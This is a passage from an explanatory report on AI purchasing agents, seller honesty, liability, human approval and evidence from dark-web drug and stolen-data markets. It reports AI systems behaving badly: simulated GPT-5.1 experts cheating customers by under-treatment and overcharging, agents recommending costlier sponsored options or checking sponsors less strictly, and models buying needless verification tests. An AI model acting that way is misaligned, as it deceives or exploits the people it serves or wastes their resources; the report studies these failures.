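Critics can fairly say that agents will check too much. In *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?*, Chu and Huang (2026) gave seven models 74 scenarios in which they could pay to test one of two collaborators before starting work. No test was worth its price in 32 of these scenarios, but six of the seven models still bought tests in some of them. Claude Sonnet 5 did so in 29 and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 26. More than half of all these needless tests could not have improved a later decision. Models also skipped useful tests, as Claude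 Haiku 4.5 did in 8 of the other 42 scenarios.

These are failures to apply the rule, and they look fixable, since GPT-5.6 Sol made the best choice at every stage in 97% of the benchmark's 324 scenarios. But giving a model the right probabilities may not be enough. When Chu and Huang did this in a subset of the scenarios, GPT-6 Luna corrected four of its six mistakes but made three new ones. *Calibrate-Then-Act* (2026) gives a more encouraging example from programming, in which a model weighed its uncertainty about a file's format against the effort of testing it. For very small purchases, even deciding whether to check could cost more than it saves, so a fixed policy of occasional random checks is probably best.

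Delay is a more serious problem when other buyers want the same item. In the example with 80% honest sellers, checking is still worthwhile unless the wait gives someone else more than a 44% chance of buying first. Few purchases are that urgent, and a seller's claim that another buyer is waiting may be false. An agent's owner can also create urgency by setting deadlines. In *BazaarBench*, some agents had to meet sales targets and make at least two purchases within three simulated days. Of their completed purchases, 19% involved an item that the seller had overstated, did not own or had promised to someone else, compared with 14% for agents without deadlines.

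The objection about new sellers is harder to answer. An agent has little evidence about a newcomer, so it will assume a higher chance of a false claim and check more. Honest newcomers then face delays and false alarms that established sellers avoid. If each check has a 5% false-alarm rate, an honest seller has a 64% chance of failing at least one of twenty independent checks. If agents share their findings, the seller could lose most of its customers because of that one failure. Sellers should therefore be able to demand a second check by a different method before an agent shares a bad result.

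But newcomers would do worse with buyers that could not check at all. At a price of 70, an agent without a check should refuse any seller whose claim has more than a 30% chance of being false. With the check, it can profitably deal with sellers until that chance reaches about 75%. Random checks on established sellers would also spread the burden more evenly and catch those who had started to cheat.

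Trial orders can also help new sellers enter the market, but agents may place too few of them. Chu and Huang included 15 scenarios in which the best opening move cost slightly more at first but revealed how reliable a partner was. GPT-5.6 Sol made that move in all 15, Claude Sonnet 5 in one and Claude Haiku 4.5 in none. Even an agent that reasons perfectly for its owner will place fewer trial orders than would be best for buyers as a group, because most of what it learns benefits other people. Avery and colleagues show that it can be efficient for someone to try an unproven product at an expected loss if later buyers compensate them. A company running many purchasing agents could arrange this by sending a small share of its orders to new sellers and spreading any losses across all its customers.

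## The case for liability, honest sellers and human approval

A check that would benefit twenty buyers may cost more than any one of them will pay, but the seller could run it once and tell them all the result. A seller who had to repay every buyer for a false claim would have good reason to run the check. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in 1970 that the cost of an accident should fall on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. For a false claim about goods or data, that is usually the seller. On this view, sellers and platforms should pay for false claims, developers should make selling agents honest, and a person should approve any purchase that could go badly wrong, so that purchasing agents don't have to police the market.

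### A simulated market with liability

Alexander Erlei and Lukas Meub tested a simple form of liability in *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*. GPT-5.1, a model from late 2025, played four experts and four customers in each market. Every customer had a problem that was equally likely to be big or small, and only the experts could tell which. Solving it was worth 10 to the customer, and a customer who stayed out of the market received 1.6. A major treatment cost the expert 6 and solved either kind of problem, while a minor one cost 2 and solved only small problems.

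Each expert posted two prices, and each customer chose an expert or stayed out. An expert could cheat by giving a minor treatment for a big problem (under-treatment), giving a major treatment for a small one (over-treatment), or charging the major price for a minor treatment (overcharging). Erlei and Meub ran 50 single-round markets for each combination of legal rule and instruction to the experts. These are the results when the experts had no instruction about their goal:

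| Rule | What the rule prevents | Prices that theory predicts (minor, major) | Average prices GPT-5.1 posted | Customers who bought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | Any, 3 | 5, 8 | None |
| Verifiability | Overcharging | 3, 7 | 4, 7 | All |
| Liability | Under-treatment | Any, 5 | 8, 8 | All |

With no rule, a selfish expert gives everyone the minor treatment and charges the major price. That treatment works half the time, so it is worth 5 on average. A customer who pays 8 for it loses 3, so the customers were right to stay out.

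Under verifiability, customers could have predicted cheating from the experts' profit margins, but they seem to have looked only at prices. An expert that charges 3 for the minor treatment and 7 for the major one earns 1 on either, so it has no reason to cheat. At prices of 4 and 7, it earns 2 on the minor treatment and 1 on the major one, so a customer should expect the minor treatment every time. Buying is then worth 5 − 4 = 1 to the customer, less than the 1.6 for not buying, yet every customer bought. When Erlei and Meub told the experts to maximise their own payoff, the experts posted prices of 5 and 9, which gave them equal margins, and no customer bought.

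Liability brought every customer into the market, whatever instructions the experts were given. It had also worked in the experiments with people by Dulleck and colleagues, which this simulation copied. But customers gained little, because proper treatment creates an average gain of 6 and the expert keeps 4 of it at a price of 8.

The simulated rule was also much stronger than any real law, because it made under-treatment impossible. Real liability takes effect only after a customer has noticed the failure, found the seller and proved the case. The simulation shows that AI customers will buy once they have a guarantee, but it doesn't test whether the threat of a lawsuit would make a seller honest.

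### Who pays for a false claim

Sellers are generally liable for false factual claims, including those made by their software. In 2024, a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after the chatbot on its website gave him wrong information about bereavement fares. The airline had argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) applied the same principle to AI agents in March 2026. Its guidance, *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents*, tells businesses they are responsible if their agents break the law. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) notes that this holds even if another company designed or supplied the agent. The guidance is not legally binding, according to RPC's *CMA guidance on complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026), but the law behind it is. Ashurst's *Free agent?*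 adds that the CMA can fine a company up to 10% of its global turnover for breaches, including misleading practices.

The US Federal Trade Commission took a similar position in 2024, when it announced five cases over deceptive uses of AI and said existing law had no exemption for AI. EU law gives consumers a remedy when goods or digital content don't match the contract.

A buyer who relied on a false claim has several ways to recover the money:

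| Route | What the buyer has to show | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| Express warranty (US), or goods not as described (UK) | The seller stated a fact about the item, and it was false | The seller |
| Misrepresentation | A false statement of fact helped persuade the buyer to agree | The seller |
| Chargeback | The item never arrived or doesn't match its description, or the cardholder didn't authorise the payment | Usually the seller, through its bank |
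| Section 75 of the UK's Consumer Credit Act | The seller broke the contract or misrepresented an item costing more than £100 and up to £30,000 | The credit card company or the seller |

The wording of a claim matters for most of these routes. "At least 95% of these labels are correct" is a statement of fact, while "superb quality" is usually sales talk. An agent should ask for specific claims and have the seller put them in the contract. This is especially useful for datasets, because American warranty law mainly covers goods, and a downloaded file may not count as goods.

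Using an agent also creates a problem of proof, because if the owner never saw the listing, the seller might argue that a false statement in it persuaded nobody. A court would probably reject that argument, since the owner sent the agent to read listings, but the owner would still need a record of what the agent read and why it bought. PYMNTS's *Banks Call for Audit Trail From AI Shopping Instructions to Payment Outcome* (2026) reports that six banks, including NatWest and Bank of America, want a similar auditable record of what the customer asked for, what authority the customer gave the agent, and what happened before and after payment.

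Card disputes often depend on whether the cardholder authorised the payment. Two decisions by the Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles disputes between British customers and financial firms, illustrate this for ordinary payments. In *DRN 5489006*, a business had to bear a chargeback because it couldn't show that the real cardholder had authorised an online payment. In *DRN 5833666*, a customer was not entitled to a refund of payments he had probably authorised himself.

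An owner who gave an agent permission to spend will usually be in the second customer's position, able to complain that the goods don't match their description but not that the payment was unauthorised. Better proof of the agent's authority, which payment protocols such as AP2 provide, may therefore protect sellers more than buyers. EMVCo (2026), the card industry's technical standards body, has published a draft framework for showing that a consumer delegated a purchase to an agent. Mastercard concedes that a payment may be "technically authorized" without reflecting what the user intended.

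The law is least settled when the seller told the truth and the buyer's agent made the mistake. Suppose a listing says accurately that a dataset covers only Spain, and the agent buys it for a firm that needs data on France. The seller is not at fault, so the firm bears the loss unless it can recover from the agent's supplier, whose terms may exclude such claims. The Payments Association's *Agentic commerce in UK retail*, based on a survey of 100 senior finance and risk managers at online retailers, calls liability for agents' purchases unresolved.

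### Sellers out of reach

Liability deters only sellers whom somebody can find and force to pay. If one in ten cheated buyers recovers the $70 price, the seller repays an average of $7 per false sale and keeps $63. Few buyers would sue a stranger abroad over $70, and a fine based on turnover does little to deter a seller that disappears.

The Green Sheet, a payments trade magazine, reports that a scam-detection service found that ChatGPT's shopping recommendations included fraudulent websites posing as established British retailers. A buyer deceived by such a site might have strong legal rights but no real company to enforce them against. The magazine adds that the payments industry has invested heavily in verifying that agents are genuine buyers but has almost no equivalent way to verify sellers.

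Making the platform liable would help, because a platform is easier to find than a seller and can withhold money from its sellers. Suppose it earns a 10% commission and must refund buyers in full whenever a seller's claim is false. It would lose money on any seller whose claims are false more than 10% of the time, so it would have a reason to remove such sellers and to reject unknown ones it expected to exceed that rate. That would exclude some honest newcomers, unless the platform let them in with a deposit or a limit on early sales.

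### Honest selling agents

False claims would be rarer if the agents writing the listings refused to lie. Erlei and Meub's simulation also bears on this proposal, because they varied what the experts were supposed to care about. They ran each combination 15 times, with 16 rounds per run. They left out liability because it had already solved the problem in a single round.

Over 16 rounds, experts cut their prices and most customers started buying, but repeat business alone did not make the experts honest. In the markets with self-interested experts and no rule, almost all customers were buying by the fourth round, even though the experts planned to under-treat nearly everyone with a big problem.

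In half of the markets, customers could recognise experts they had used before. They couldn't see other customers' experiences, so this tested private memory rather than public ratings. Recognition had inconsistent effects. With self-interested experts, it lowered the four customers' combined earnings over 16 rounds from $160 to $55. They would have earned $102 by staying out of the market. With experts that had no stated objective, recognition raised customers' earnings from $103 to $184.

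Luck may explain part of these differences. If experts give everyone the minor treatment, a round creates at most 12 on average for all eight players. Markets with self-interested experts and no recognition produced about 15, so their customers probably had more small problems than expected.

The instruction made a much larger and more consistent difference. Erlei and Meub told some experts to care only about fairness between themselves and the customer. The table below compares these experts with experts that had no stated objective and with the people in the experiments by Dulleck and colleagues. The first figure in each cell is the share of big problems that experts under-treated, and the second is the share of possible gains from trade that the market achieved.

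| Market | People | GPT-5.1, no stated objective | GPT-5.1, told to be fair |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule, experts not recognisable | 73%, 13% | 100%, 47% | 2%, 89% |
| No rule, experts recognisable | 64%, 14% | 87%, 78% | 5%, 85% |
| Verifiability, experts not recognisable | 53%, 34% | 100%, 9% | 0%, 75% |
| Verifiability, experts recognisable | 36%, 46% | 99%, 50% | 2%, 83% |

People sometimes cheated, and became more honest when customers could recognise them or verify the treatment. GPT-5.1 cheated almost always or almost never, depending mainly on one sentence in its instructions. Its customers also tended to choose the same seller. Among experts with no stated objective, those who attracted any customers had about three on average, compared with about 1.6 in the human markets, so a single dishonest seller could harm more buyers.

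The model may have cheated so often when given no objective partly because of the setting. Erlei and Meub told it to act as a participant in an experiment and find a strategy for the game, and they labelled the two sides only "Player A" and "Player B". It might have treated cheating as a legitimate move in a game, even if it wouldn't do so when selling someone a real dataset.

Whether sellers would choose fair agents depends on how much those agents earn. With no rule, fair experts earned −0.01 per round when customers couldn't recognise them and 0.93 when they could, compared with 2.04 and 2.17 for experts with no stated objective. Under verifiability, fair experts earned 0.85 and 1.15, more than the 0.69 and 0.87 earned by experts with no stated objective. This is encouraging for rules that let buyers see what they received. But all four experts in a market had the same instruction, so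 the experiment doesn't show whether one cheat among three fair experts would earn more than the fair ones. Experts told to maximise the total payoff of both sides were also honest, but without a rule they lost about $60 between them over 16 rounds, so a business wouldn't keep using them.

A developer could train every selling agent it supplies to be honest, so that honesty wouldn't depend on each owner's instructions. But a dishonest seller can choose another developer's model or retrain one that anybody can download. Training agents for profit can also make them less honest. Even an honest agent can repeat its owner's lies. If the owner says that 95% of the crop labels are correct when only 60% are, the agent may have no way to tell.

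Honest selling agents therefore do more to reduce false claims than to remove the need for checks. Even if they halved the share of false claims from 20% to 10%, the $2 check in the earlier example would still be worth buying.

### When a person should approve

Asking the owner before a risky purchase adds a check by someone the seller's text cannot directly instruct. The owner may also know something the agent does not, such as that a supposed supplier went out of business last month. Customers also seem to want some control. NatWest's *Agentic Payments*, which presents the bank's own research, concludes that they want reassurance as well as convenience.

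But people's attention is limited. Suppose reading a request takes $1 worth of the owner's time, 5% of the claims that reach the owner are false, and an attentive owner spots 30% of those. On average, asking saves 0.05 × 0.3 × the possible loss, so it is worthwhile when the possible loss is above about $67. If the agent sends so many requests that the owner spots only 5% of false claims, the threshold rises to $400. An agent that asks about every small purchase therefore makes approval less useful for the large ones.

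Hospitals have had this problem for years. A 2006 review by Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues found that doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of drug safety alerts. Many of those alerts were irrelevant, so doctors were often right to override them, but frequent false alarms make a serious one easier to dismiss.

People may also reject good options. In *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market*, Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026) studied how people choose among AI systems of hidden quality. Participants worked on three tasks, including spotting deceptive hotel reviews. In each of ten rounds, they could decide for themselves or delegate to one of ten AI systems, some of which were poor. Each system had one score for accuracy and another for data quality. Some participants saw neither score, some saw only the accuracy score, and some saw both.

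People who saw neither score delegated too little when poor systems were rare and too much when they were common. Showing people only the accuracy score improved their choices enough to offset a doubling of the number of poor systems. People who saw both scores avoided the poor systems, but delegated only about 58% of decisions to systems that were right 90% of the time. This caution left them about 20% worse off than if they had delegated everything.

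These participants were choosing AI systems, not approving purchases, but approval screens probably have similar problems. A short request that gives the price, the most important unverified claim and the likely loss if that claim is false should work better than a long report. People may still refuse too often, so an agent's operator should count both the good purchases people reject and the bad ones they stop.

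### Whose interests the agent serves

An owner usually sees only the options that the agent presents, so approval offers little protection if the agent favours certain sellers. The six banks raised this among other concerns in September 2026. Their report, as covered in The Express Tribune's *Int'l banks warn AI shopping bots raise scam, fraud and data-privacy risks* (2026), said that consumers were "unclear if AI will act in their interests" and warned that agents might steer people towards payment methods with weaker protections. Banks earn money from card payments, which gives them a reason to object to the alternatives, but an owner whose agent pays by an irreversible transfer does lose the right to a chargeback.

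Researchers at Princeton and the University of Washington reported in 2026 that AI agents recommended sponsored options that cost more. Suppose two sellers offer equally good datasets, one for $70 and the other for $85, and the second seller pays the agent's operator a $5 commission. If the agent recommends the $85 dataset and its owner buys it, the operator gains $5 and the owner pays $15 more. The owner can catch this by comparing prices if the agent shows both offers.

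Favouritism in verification is harder to notice. An agent could sample 300 labels from the $70 dataset and report every error, but accept the sponsor's claims without testing them. Every statement in its report might be true, yet the owner would still conclude that the sponsored dataset was better. An agent should therefore apply the same checks to every serious candidate and tell the owner which claims it tested and which sellers pay its operator.

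The banks want agents to be more open about how they make decisions, and they plan to discuss their proposals with policymakers. They may have little time, since other payment companies are already moving ahead with the technology (Pizzolato, 2026, *Are banks falling behind on agentic commerce standards?*).

Changing how operators are paid would address the cause more directly. An operator that charges the owner a flat fee and takes no commission has no reason to prefer one seller over another. However, it saves money by skipping checks, while the owner bears the loss when a false claim gets through. Its contract should therefore state which checks the agent will run and require the operator to pay for losses that a skipped check would have prevented.

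## Do ratings and escrow work without courts? Dark-web drug markets

Drug markets on the dark web, the part of the internet that people can reach only through software that hides their location, are a useful test of whether ratings and escrow work without courts. The purchase is a crime, the sellers are anonymous and payment is in cryptocurrency, so a cheated buyer cannot sue, call the police or ask a bank to reverse the payment. The buyer has only the seller's ratings, the platform's escrow service and other buyers' reports on forums. A purchasing agent that deals with an unknown seller in another country may have little more to rely on.

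### How often sellers cheated

Bhaskar, Linacre and Machin (2017), in *The Economic Functioning of Online Drugs Markets*, copied listings and ratings from four large platforms between 2013 and 2016. They combined these with another researcher's data on the original Silk Road, the first large market of this kind, for a total of more than 1.5 million drug sales.

| Platform | Drug sales in the data | Negative ratings | Days open | How it ended |
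|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silk Road | 145,485 | 1.2% | 976 | Police shutdown |
| Silk Road 2.0 | 309,493 | 1.9% | 365 | Police shutdown |
| Agora | 550,627 | 2.6% | 643 | Voluntary closure |
| Evolution | 253,869 | 1.3% | 425 | Exit scam by its operators |
| Nucleus | 314,674 | 2.9% | 538 | Exit scam by its operators |

The share of negative ratings was four to ten times the 0.3% that Cabral and Hortacsu found for a few products on eBay. This share is still low for markets where a seller could take the money and disappear.

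However, the ratings probably make sellers look better than they are. *Online Illegal Cryptomarkets* (Haynie and Duxbury, 2024) reports that many of these markets require buyers to leave a rating to complete the transaction and let them revise it once the goods arrive. If a buyer never revises the rating, it isn't evidence about the goods. Averages can also hide a bad seller. In one drug category on Evolution, a single seller received 31% of all the negative ratings.

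Bad ratings reduced sellers' sales. Bhaskar and colleagues compared the monthly sales of each of 5,094 sellers with that seller's own sales in other months. When 10% of a seller's sales drew negative ratings, its sales were about 20% lower the next month. Sellers with worse ratings were also more likely to leave before the platform closed.

Whether a penalty of this size deters cheating depends on how many victims complain. Suppose a seller makes 100 sales a month, with the profits used earlier of 4 on an honest sale and 6 on a false one. Cheating ten customers earns it an extra 20. If all ten leave negative ratings, it loses about 20 sales the next month, worth 80. If only a quarter do, it loses about five sales, worth 20, and breaks even. A penalty that lasted longer than a month would deter cheating even if fewer victims complained. But the estimate may overstate the effect of ratings,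 since a seller who runs short of stock might both sell less and deliver late, which draws negative ratings.

### Do good ratings raise prices?

If buyers pay more to well-rated sellers, honest sellers have something to lose by cheating. A 2017 study by Przepiorka, Norbutas and Corten found that sellers on the original Silk Road with better rating histories asked higher prices and sold their goods faster, according to the summary in *Reputation influences collaboration within cryptomarket for drugs* (Ruiter, 2019). The price effect was small. A seller with ten times as many positive ratings charged about 5% more, going by the estimate quoted in *Uncertainty and risk* (Munksgaard and Tzanetakis, 2022).

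Other researchers have not found a consistent premium. Hardy and Norgaard studied cannabis listings in *Reputation in the Internet Black Market*, and Munksgaard and Tzanetakis report that their estimates do not fit the idea that good ratings raise prices. Munksgaard and Tzanetakis tracked the prices of cannabis, cocaine and heroin listings on two markets between 2018 and 2020. Positive ratings clearly raised prices in only two of the six combinations of drug and market. They also found a premium when they analysed all three drugs together, as Przepiorka and colleagues had done, but it was not consistent when they analysed each drug separately.

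*Dealing with uncertainty* offers a cleaner test. It studies what happened when one of the two dominant platforms unexpectedly disappeared and sellers had to start again elsewhere without their ratings. Prices fell by up to 9% on average, and both prices and ratings took about three months to recover. The fall in prices is close to the 8.1% premium that an established name earned in the eBay postcard experiment, but some of it may have happened because the platform's disappearance made buyers more cautious.

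*The Risk Creates the Reward* (Holtkamp, Duxbury and Haynie, 2025), a study of 10,465 exchanges on one market, helps explain why the results differ. Good ratings raised prices more for drugs such as heroin than for prescription drugs, which buyers could often recognise from the manufacturer's packaging or markings. This suggests that a seller's reputation matters less when a buyer has other evidence of quality. The paper also cites a review of research on online markets in general, in which about 41% of studies found that a good reputation had no effect on prices or lowered them.

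Taylor's master's thesis, *Rain Drop, Drop Top, Putting These Pounds in Your Mailbox* (2026), covers 43,208 listings on AlphaBay, including weapons, counterfeits and fraud services as well as drugs. Better ratings were associated with higher prices for nearly all types of product, and favourable written reviews for fewer. The thesis compares different sellers' listings, so well-rated sellers may have charged more because their goods were better.

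A premium this small and uneven is probably not the main reason sellers behaved honestly. They had more to gain from keeping their customers. Munksgaard and Tzanetakis suggest that successful sellers may even cut prices to avoid holding large stocks. They also found that samples and introductory offers were 9% to 34% cheaper than regular goods. Those discounts resemble the dues newcomers pay in Friedman and Resnick's model.

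### What buyers could not judge

Buyers rarely complained about the quality of the drugs. Bhaskar and colleagues sorted the comments on 32,574 negative ratings by subject. About 60% concerned delivery, 29% described scams and only 6.6% concerned quality. Of all ratings, positive and negative, about one in 600 complained about quality.

Bhaskar and colleagues conclude that quality was high and compare the ratings with street sales. When undercover police in the United States bought drugs on the street and had them tested, 8.2% of heroin purchases and 7.2% of cocaine purchases were rip-offs. On the five platforms, at most 3.8% of ratings for either drug were negative. But this compares laboratory results with customers' opinions. A buyer knows whether a package arrived and may notice if the contents have no effect, but few could tell 70% pure cocaine from 50% pure cocaine or identify what the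 seller had mixed in. Purity is therefore largely a credence quality, and the absence of complaints is weak evidence about it.

Laboratory tests show more mixed results. In 2016, Fernando Caudevilla and colleagues published results from a Spanish service that had tested 219 samples for people who bought drugs on the dark web. In 91% of the samples, the main ingredient was the advertised drug, a much higher share than one would expect if bad sellers had driven out good ones. But about 40% of the cocaine samples also contained levamisole, a drug vets use to treat worms. Buyers chose which samples to send, so these figures may not represent the whole market. Even so, if buyers had been able to detect levamisole, they would surely have complained about quality more than once in 600 ratings.

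Buyers also gave sellers bad ratings for problems the sellers had not caused. In February 2014, hackers stole at least $2.6 million in bitcoin from Silk Road 2.0. The share of negative ratings there rose from 0.9% that January to 2.1% in July. Sellers' ratings on Agora fell when the platform was slow to process payments. An agent should therefore check whether a run of complaints affects one seller or sellers across the platform.

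A platform can test goods itself if it expects to stay open long enough to benefit. Vital City's *A Narcotics Everything Store* describes Hydra, a Russian market that operated from 2015 until American and German authorities closed it in 2022. Hydra ran selective tests of drug quality and settled disputes between buyers and sellers. Drug markets on the dark web have lasted 232 days on average, so most operators have little reason to pay for a laboratory.

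### Why escrow listings sold less

Sellers on AlphaBay could offer escrow or demand payment in advance. In *Trust intermediary in a cryptomarket for illegal drugs*, Andrei, Barrera and colleagues (2023) studied 30,459 drug listings there from March 2015 to January 2017, about 80% of which used escrow. After allowing for the date, they found that listings with escrow made 5.4 fewer sales on average than the same seller's listings without it. The average listing made about 15 sales.

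Buyers seem to have valued escrow most when the order was large and they knew little about the seller. For orders above about $1,100, escrow listings sold more. The estimates also imply that escrow starts to help at about $340 for a seller with no reviews and at about $1,300 for one with 50 positive reviews.

Andrei and colleagues suggest that escrow may weaken trust between traders. Their evidence is that buyers who paid in advance left warmer comments and mentioned trust more often. But the same pattern would appear if regular customers paid in advance because they already trusted the seller.

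On a later market that Munksgaard and Tzanetakis studied, asking prices were also lower with advance payment than with escrow, by about 6% for cannabis, 3% for heroin and 1% for cocaine. Price alone cannot explain the difference in sales on AlphaBay, because Andrei and colleagues found almost the same difference after controlling for price.

Trust could explain both findings. Suppose an order costs 100 through escrow, with a full refund if nothing arrives, or 94 in advance with no refund. Paying in advance is cheaper on average if the chance of non-delivery is below 6%. A returning customer of a reliable seller would take the discount, while a new customer who feared a 10% chance of non-delivery would choose escrow. Sellers with loyal customers could then avoid escrow, charge less and still sell more.

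The evidence that trusted sellers avoided escrow is weak, though. AlphaBay sellers with more repeat business used escrow less, but 305 extra repeat sales lowered the chance of using it by only one percentage point. The number of positive reviews made no clear difference. It seems more likely that new customers bought through escrow while regular customers paid the same sellers in advance. Sellers may also have demanded advance payment for their most popular goods because buyers would still order them. In either case, the lower sales do not show that escrow fails the buyers who need it.

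### When the seller or the escrow holder disappears

Sellers with good reputations were best placed to run an exit scam, because buyers were more willing to pay them in advance. Scams account for about 0.7% of all ratings in Bhaskar and colleagues' data. The temptation grows with the size of the order. Andrei and colleagues point out that cheating on one very large order can bring in far more than a seller would lose by forfeiting its account and AlphaBay's $300 deposit.

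Escrow shifts much of this temptation from the seller to the platform. Bhaskar and colleagues list 83 closed platforms. Of these, 37 ended in an exit scam, 24 closed voluntarily, 10 closed after a hack and the police shut down 7. The reason for the other 5 closures is unclear. Half of the platforms lasted 110 days or less.

Evolution was the market leader when its operators shut it down in March 2015 and kept the money in escrow. They reputedly took more than $12 million, about three weeks of the platform's drug sales. If Evolution charged the 6.23% commission that the original Silk Road first charged, its weekly sales of about $4 million would have earned the operators about $250,000, so the theft was worth 48 weeks of commission. Operators who expected the police to arrive within a year had a strong reason to steal first. The sellers' excellent ratings gave buyers no warning because they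 covered the sellers, not the platform.

Rapid growth can make the temptation worse. After police closed the original Silk Road, many of its users moved to Sheep Marketplace, where the number of drug listings nearly doubled in two weeks. A month later its operators disappeared with the money. By contrast, Black Market Reloaded, which was also struggling with new users, announced its closure in advance and gave people time to withdraw their funds, as did Agora.

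Multisignature escrow was already available as a technical remedy. It requires two of the three parties (buyer, seller and platform) to agree before anyone can move the money, so the platform cannot take it alone. Evolution claimed to offer this, but buyers and sellers hardly used it, possibly because it took extra effort. On Empire, one of the later markets that Munksgaard and Tzanetakis studied, it covered 11% of the observed cannabis listings and only 1% of the heroin listings. Protection may therefore do little if users must choose it and set it up for each order instead of getting it by default.

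Market operators have continued to cheat their users. Empire vanished in August 2020, apparently with its customers' money. According to US prosecutors, the operator of Incognito Market stole at least $1 million of users' deposits in March 2024. He then threatened to publish records of their transactions unless they paid him. An escrow holder can misuse its customers' information as well as their money, so a purchasing agent should give it only the information the transaction requires.

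Even large thefts did not stop people from trading. Five weeks after Evolution disappeared, the remaining platforms had 43,622 drug listings, more than all the platforms, including Evolution, had before. The median purchase was only about £40, so many buyers would have lost little, and the main alternative was buying on the street. Their return shows that they would accept the risk, but it does not show that escrow with an anonymous operator is safe.

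### What carries over to AI buyers

An AI buyer in a legal market can choose an escrow company with a known owner, a licence and assets that a court could seize. Such a company is much less likely to commit an exit scam. The risk returns if the agent uses an anonymous operator, and hackers can rob an honest operator too.

Andrei and colleagues estimate that returning customers accounted for between 15% and 34% of trade on AlphaBay. A seller who cheated one of these customers risked losing their future orders. A seller has a similar reason to be honest with an agent that buys a weekly feed of food prices, but not with one that buys a single used bicycle.

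The low complaint rates are also a poor guide to what an AI buyer should expect, because many of the worst experiences are missing from the data. The estimates of how far bad ratings reduced sales cover only sellers with at least three consecutive months of data, about 73% of those on the four platforms. They therefore exclude a seller who collected payments for a few weeks and vanished. When a platform disappeared, buyers with open orders had nowhere to leave a rating. The five platforms in the table had also survived long enough to become large. A purchasing agent would underestimate the risk of fraud if it looked only at sellers who are still trading, so it should also count closed accounts.

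Starting again under a new name was expensive for successful drug sellers. *Dealing with uncertainty* estimates that sellers whom buyers recognised as good earned $1,650 more per week. A seller who needed three months to rebuild a reputation could therefore lose up to about $21,000, or about half of that if the gap closed steadily. This is far more than AlphaBay's deposit, or the $12 that using a new name cost a seller over ten sales in the postcard experiment.

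This protection would be much weaker against a party running several Sybil sellers, because that party could cheat under one name and keep selling under another without a three-month wait. False ratings may also be cheaper for AI sellers. At Silk Road's original rate, a drug seller who bought their own goods would have paid about £2.50 in commission on a typical £40 sale, while a rating in the agent registry on Base costs less than a cent.

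Sellers on Agora averaged about 210 rated drug sales each over its 21 months, so a bad rating could appear in time to warn most of a seller's later customers. AI buyers may order so quickly that they commit to a purchase before such a rating appears.

On the other hand, fast checks would leave less money in escrow to steal. If agents could inspect their purchases and release payment within an hour, a platform with Evolution's $4 million of weekly sales would hold only about $24,000 at a time. Its operators would earn more than that in a day from a 6.23% commission, so they would gain more by staying in business. The platform would have to hold the money much longer to cover faults that take weeks to appear, as some labelling errors do.

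## What happens when data cannot be checked? Dark-web markets in stolen data

Drug buyers could at least tell whether a package had arrived, but someone who buys stolen data may receive the file and still not know whether its contents are genuine, out of date or already sold to twenty other buyers. Criminals have traded card numbers, passwords and personal records online for more than twenty years, at first in open chat rooms and later on forums, in shops and through messaging apps, on both the ordinary web and the dark web. These markets provide the closest natural evidence on selling data to suspicious strangers. Researchers disagree about whether the early ones worked so badly because data was hard to verify or because the venues did not enforce any rules.

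### The cheats' tax

Herley and Florêncio argued in *Nobody Sells Gold for the Price of Silver* (2010) that the chat rooms were lemons markets, in which only the sellers knew whether they intended to deliver. Screenshots of account balances proved nothing because anyone could edit them. Payments were irreversible, and an exposed cheat could return under a new nickname. On one channel, 22% of the card numbers posted could not have been real card numbers. Buyers also usually needed to be a record's only customer, but nothing stopped a seller from selling it many times.

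Herley and Florêncio describe the risk of meeting a cheat as a tax on every purchase. In their example, a record sells for $3.50 and is worth $35 to the buyer if it is genuine. To make the risk worthwhile, buyers insist on doubling their money on average, so the average record must be worth $7. If cheats supply a share *q* of the records, the average record is worth 35(1 − *q*), which equals $7 when *q* is 0.8. Out of every 1,000 sales, honest sellers collect $700 and cheats collect $2,800. A government would avoid setting a tax so high that it reduced total revenue, but cheats act independently, so each takes what it can and together they push the tax higher than would suit them as a group.

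The 80% is a fragile inference. Herley and Florêncio acknowledge that none of the studies they drew on had observed a completed sale. The $35 value is based on the assumption that banks block 90% of fraud. If banks blocked 98%, a genuine record would be worth $7, and the same equation would give no cheats. A low price can therefore mean either that cheats are common or that the goods are worth little. Marjanov and Hutchings (2025), in *SoK*, a review of research since 2010, cite an estimate that about 30% of sellers in lower-tier markets were cheats. That is a share of sellers, while the 80% is a share of sales, so they could both be right if cheats sold more than honest sellers did.

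The market in the example survives even when four records in five are worthless, because a genuine record is worth ten times its price and buyers still double their money. Lawful data rarely has such a margin because someone has to pay to collect it. In another of the paper's examples, a record costs an honest seller $1.00 to obtain and is worth $1.50 to a buyer. Trade stops once more than a third of the records are worthless. A lawful data market could therefore collapse at a level of cheating that a criminal market would survive.

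Herley and Florêncio then argue that able participants leave. A buyer who finds an honest seller can avoid the tax by returning to that seller, and a group whose members trade only with one another avoids it altogether. From this they infer that organised groups kept the valuable data, leaving the open chat rooms to newcomers, people looking for partners, sellers who could not profit from their own data, and cheats. Other studies had found that traders wanted long-term partners, which fits this account. But criminals also have reason to avoid open chat rooms because the police can read them, so the evidence doesn't show that cheating made them leave. Sellers of lawful data have no such reason to hide. If the best of them still prefer to sell privately to customers they know, an agent that searches only public listings will see a worse selection.

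The argument about trading volumes is stronger because it doesn't depend on the share of cheats. The security company Symantec added up $163 million of asking prices for card data and estimated that the cards could be worth $5.3 billion. But advertised goods may never sell, and cheats advertise goods they don't have. Herley and Florêncio assumed that a quarter of the cards sold and that buyers doubled their money, which gave an estimate of $82 million, and they thought even that was high. A purchasing agent should treat a long list of offers as weak evidence that anyone is buying.

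### A failed forum and a working one

In *Then and Now* (2015), Allodi, Corradin and Massacci accept that the chat rooms were lemons markets but argue that better rules can make a criminal market work. They compared Carders.de, a German forum whose database leaked in 2010, with a Russian forum they call HackMarket.ru to conceal its identity.

| | Carders.de | HackMarket.ru |
|---|---|---|
| Main goods | Card data | Attack tools |
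| Entry | Open registration, with five posts required before trading, and 150 posts and four months' membership for the upper tier | A background check, with proof of the applicant's identity on other underground forums |
| Ratings | Any member could rate any other | Only members with more than 30 posts could rate, with a daily limit |
| Failed trades | No procedure | A complaint with evidence, a hearing, then public listing as a cheat or a ban |
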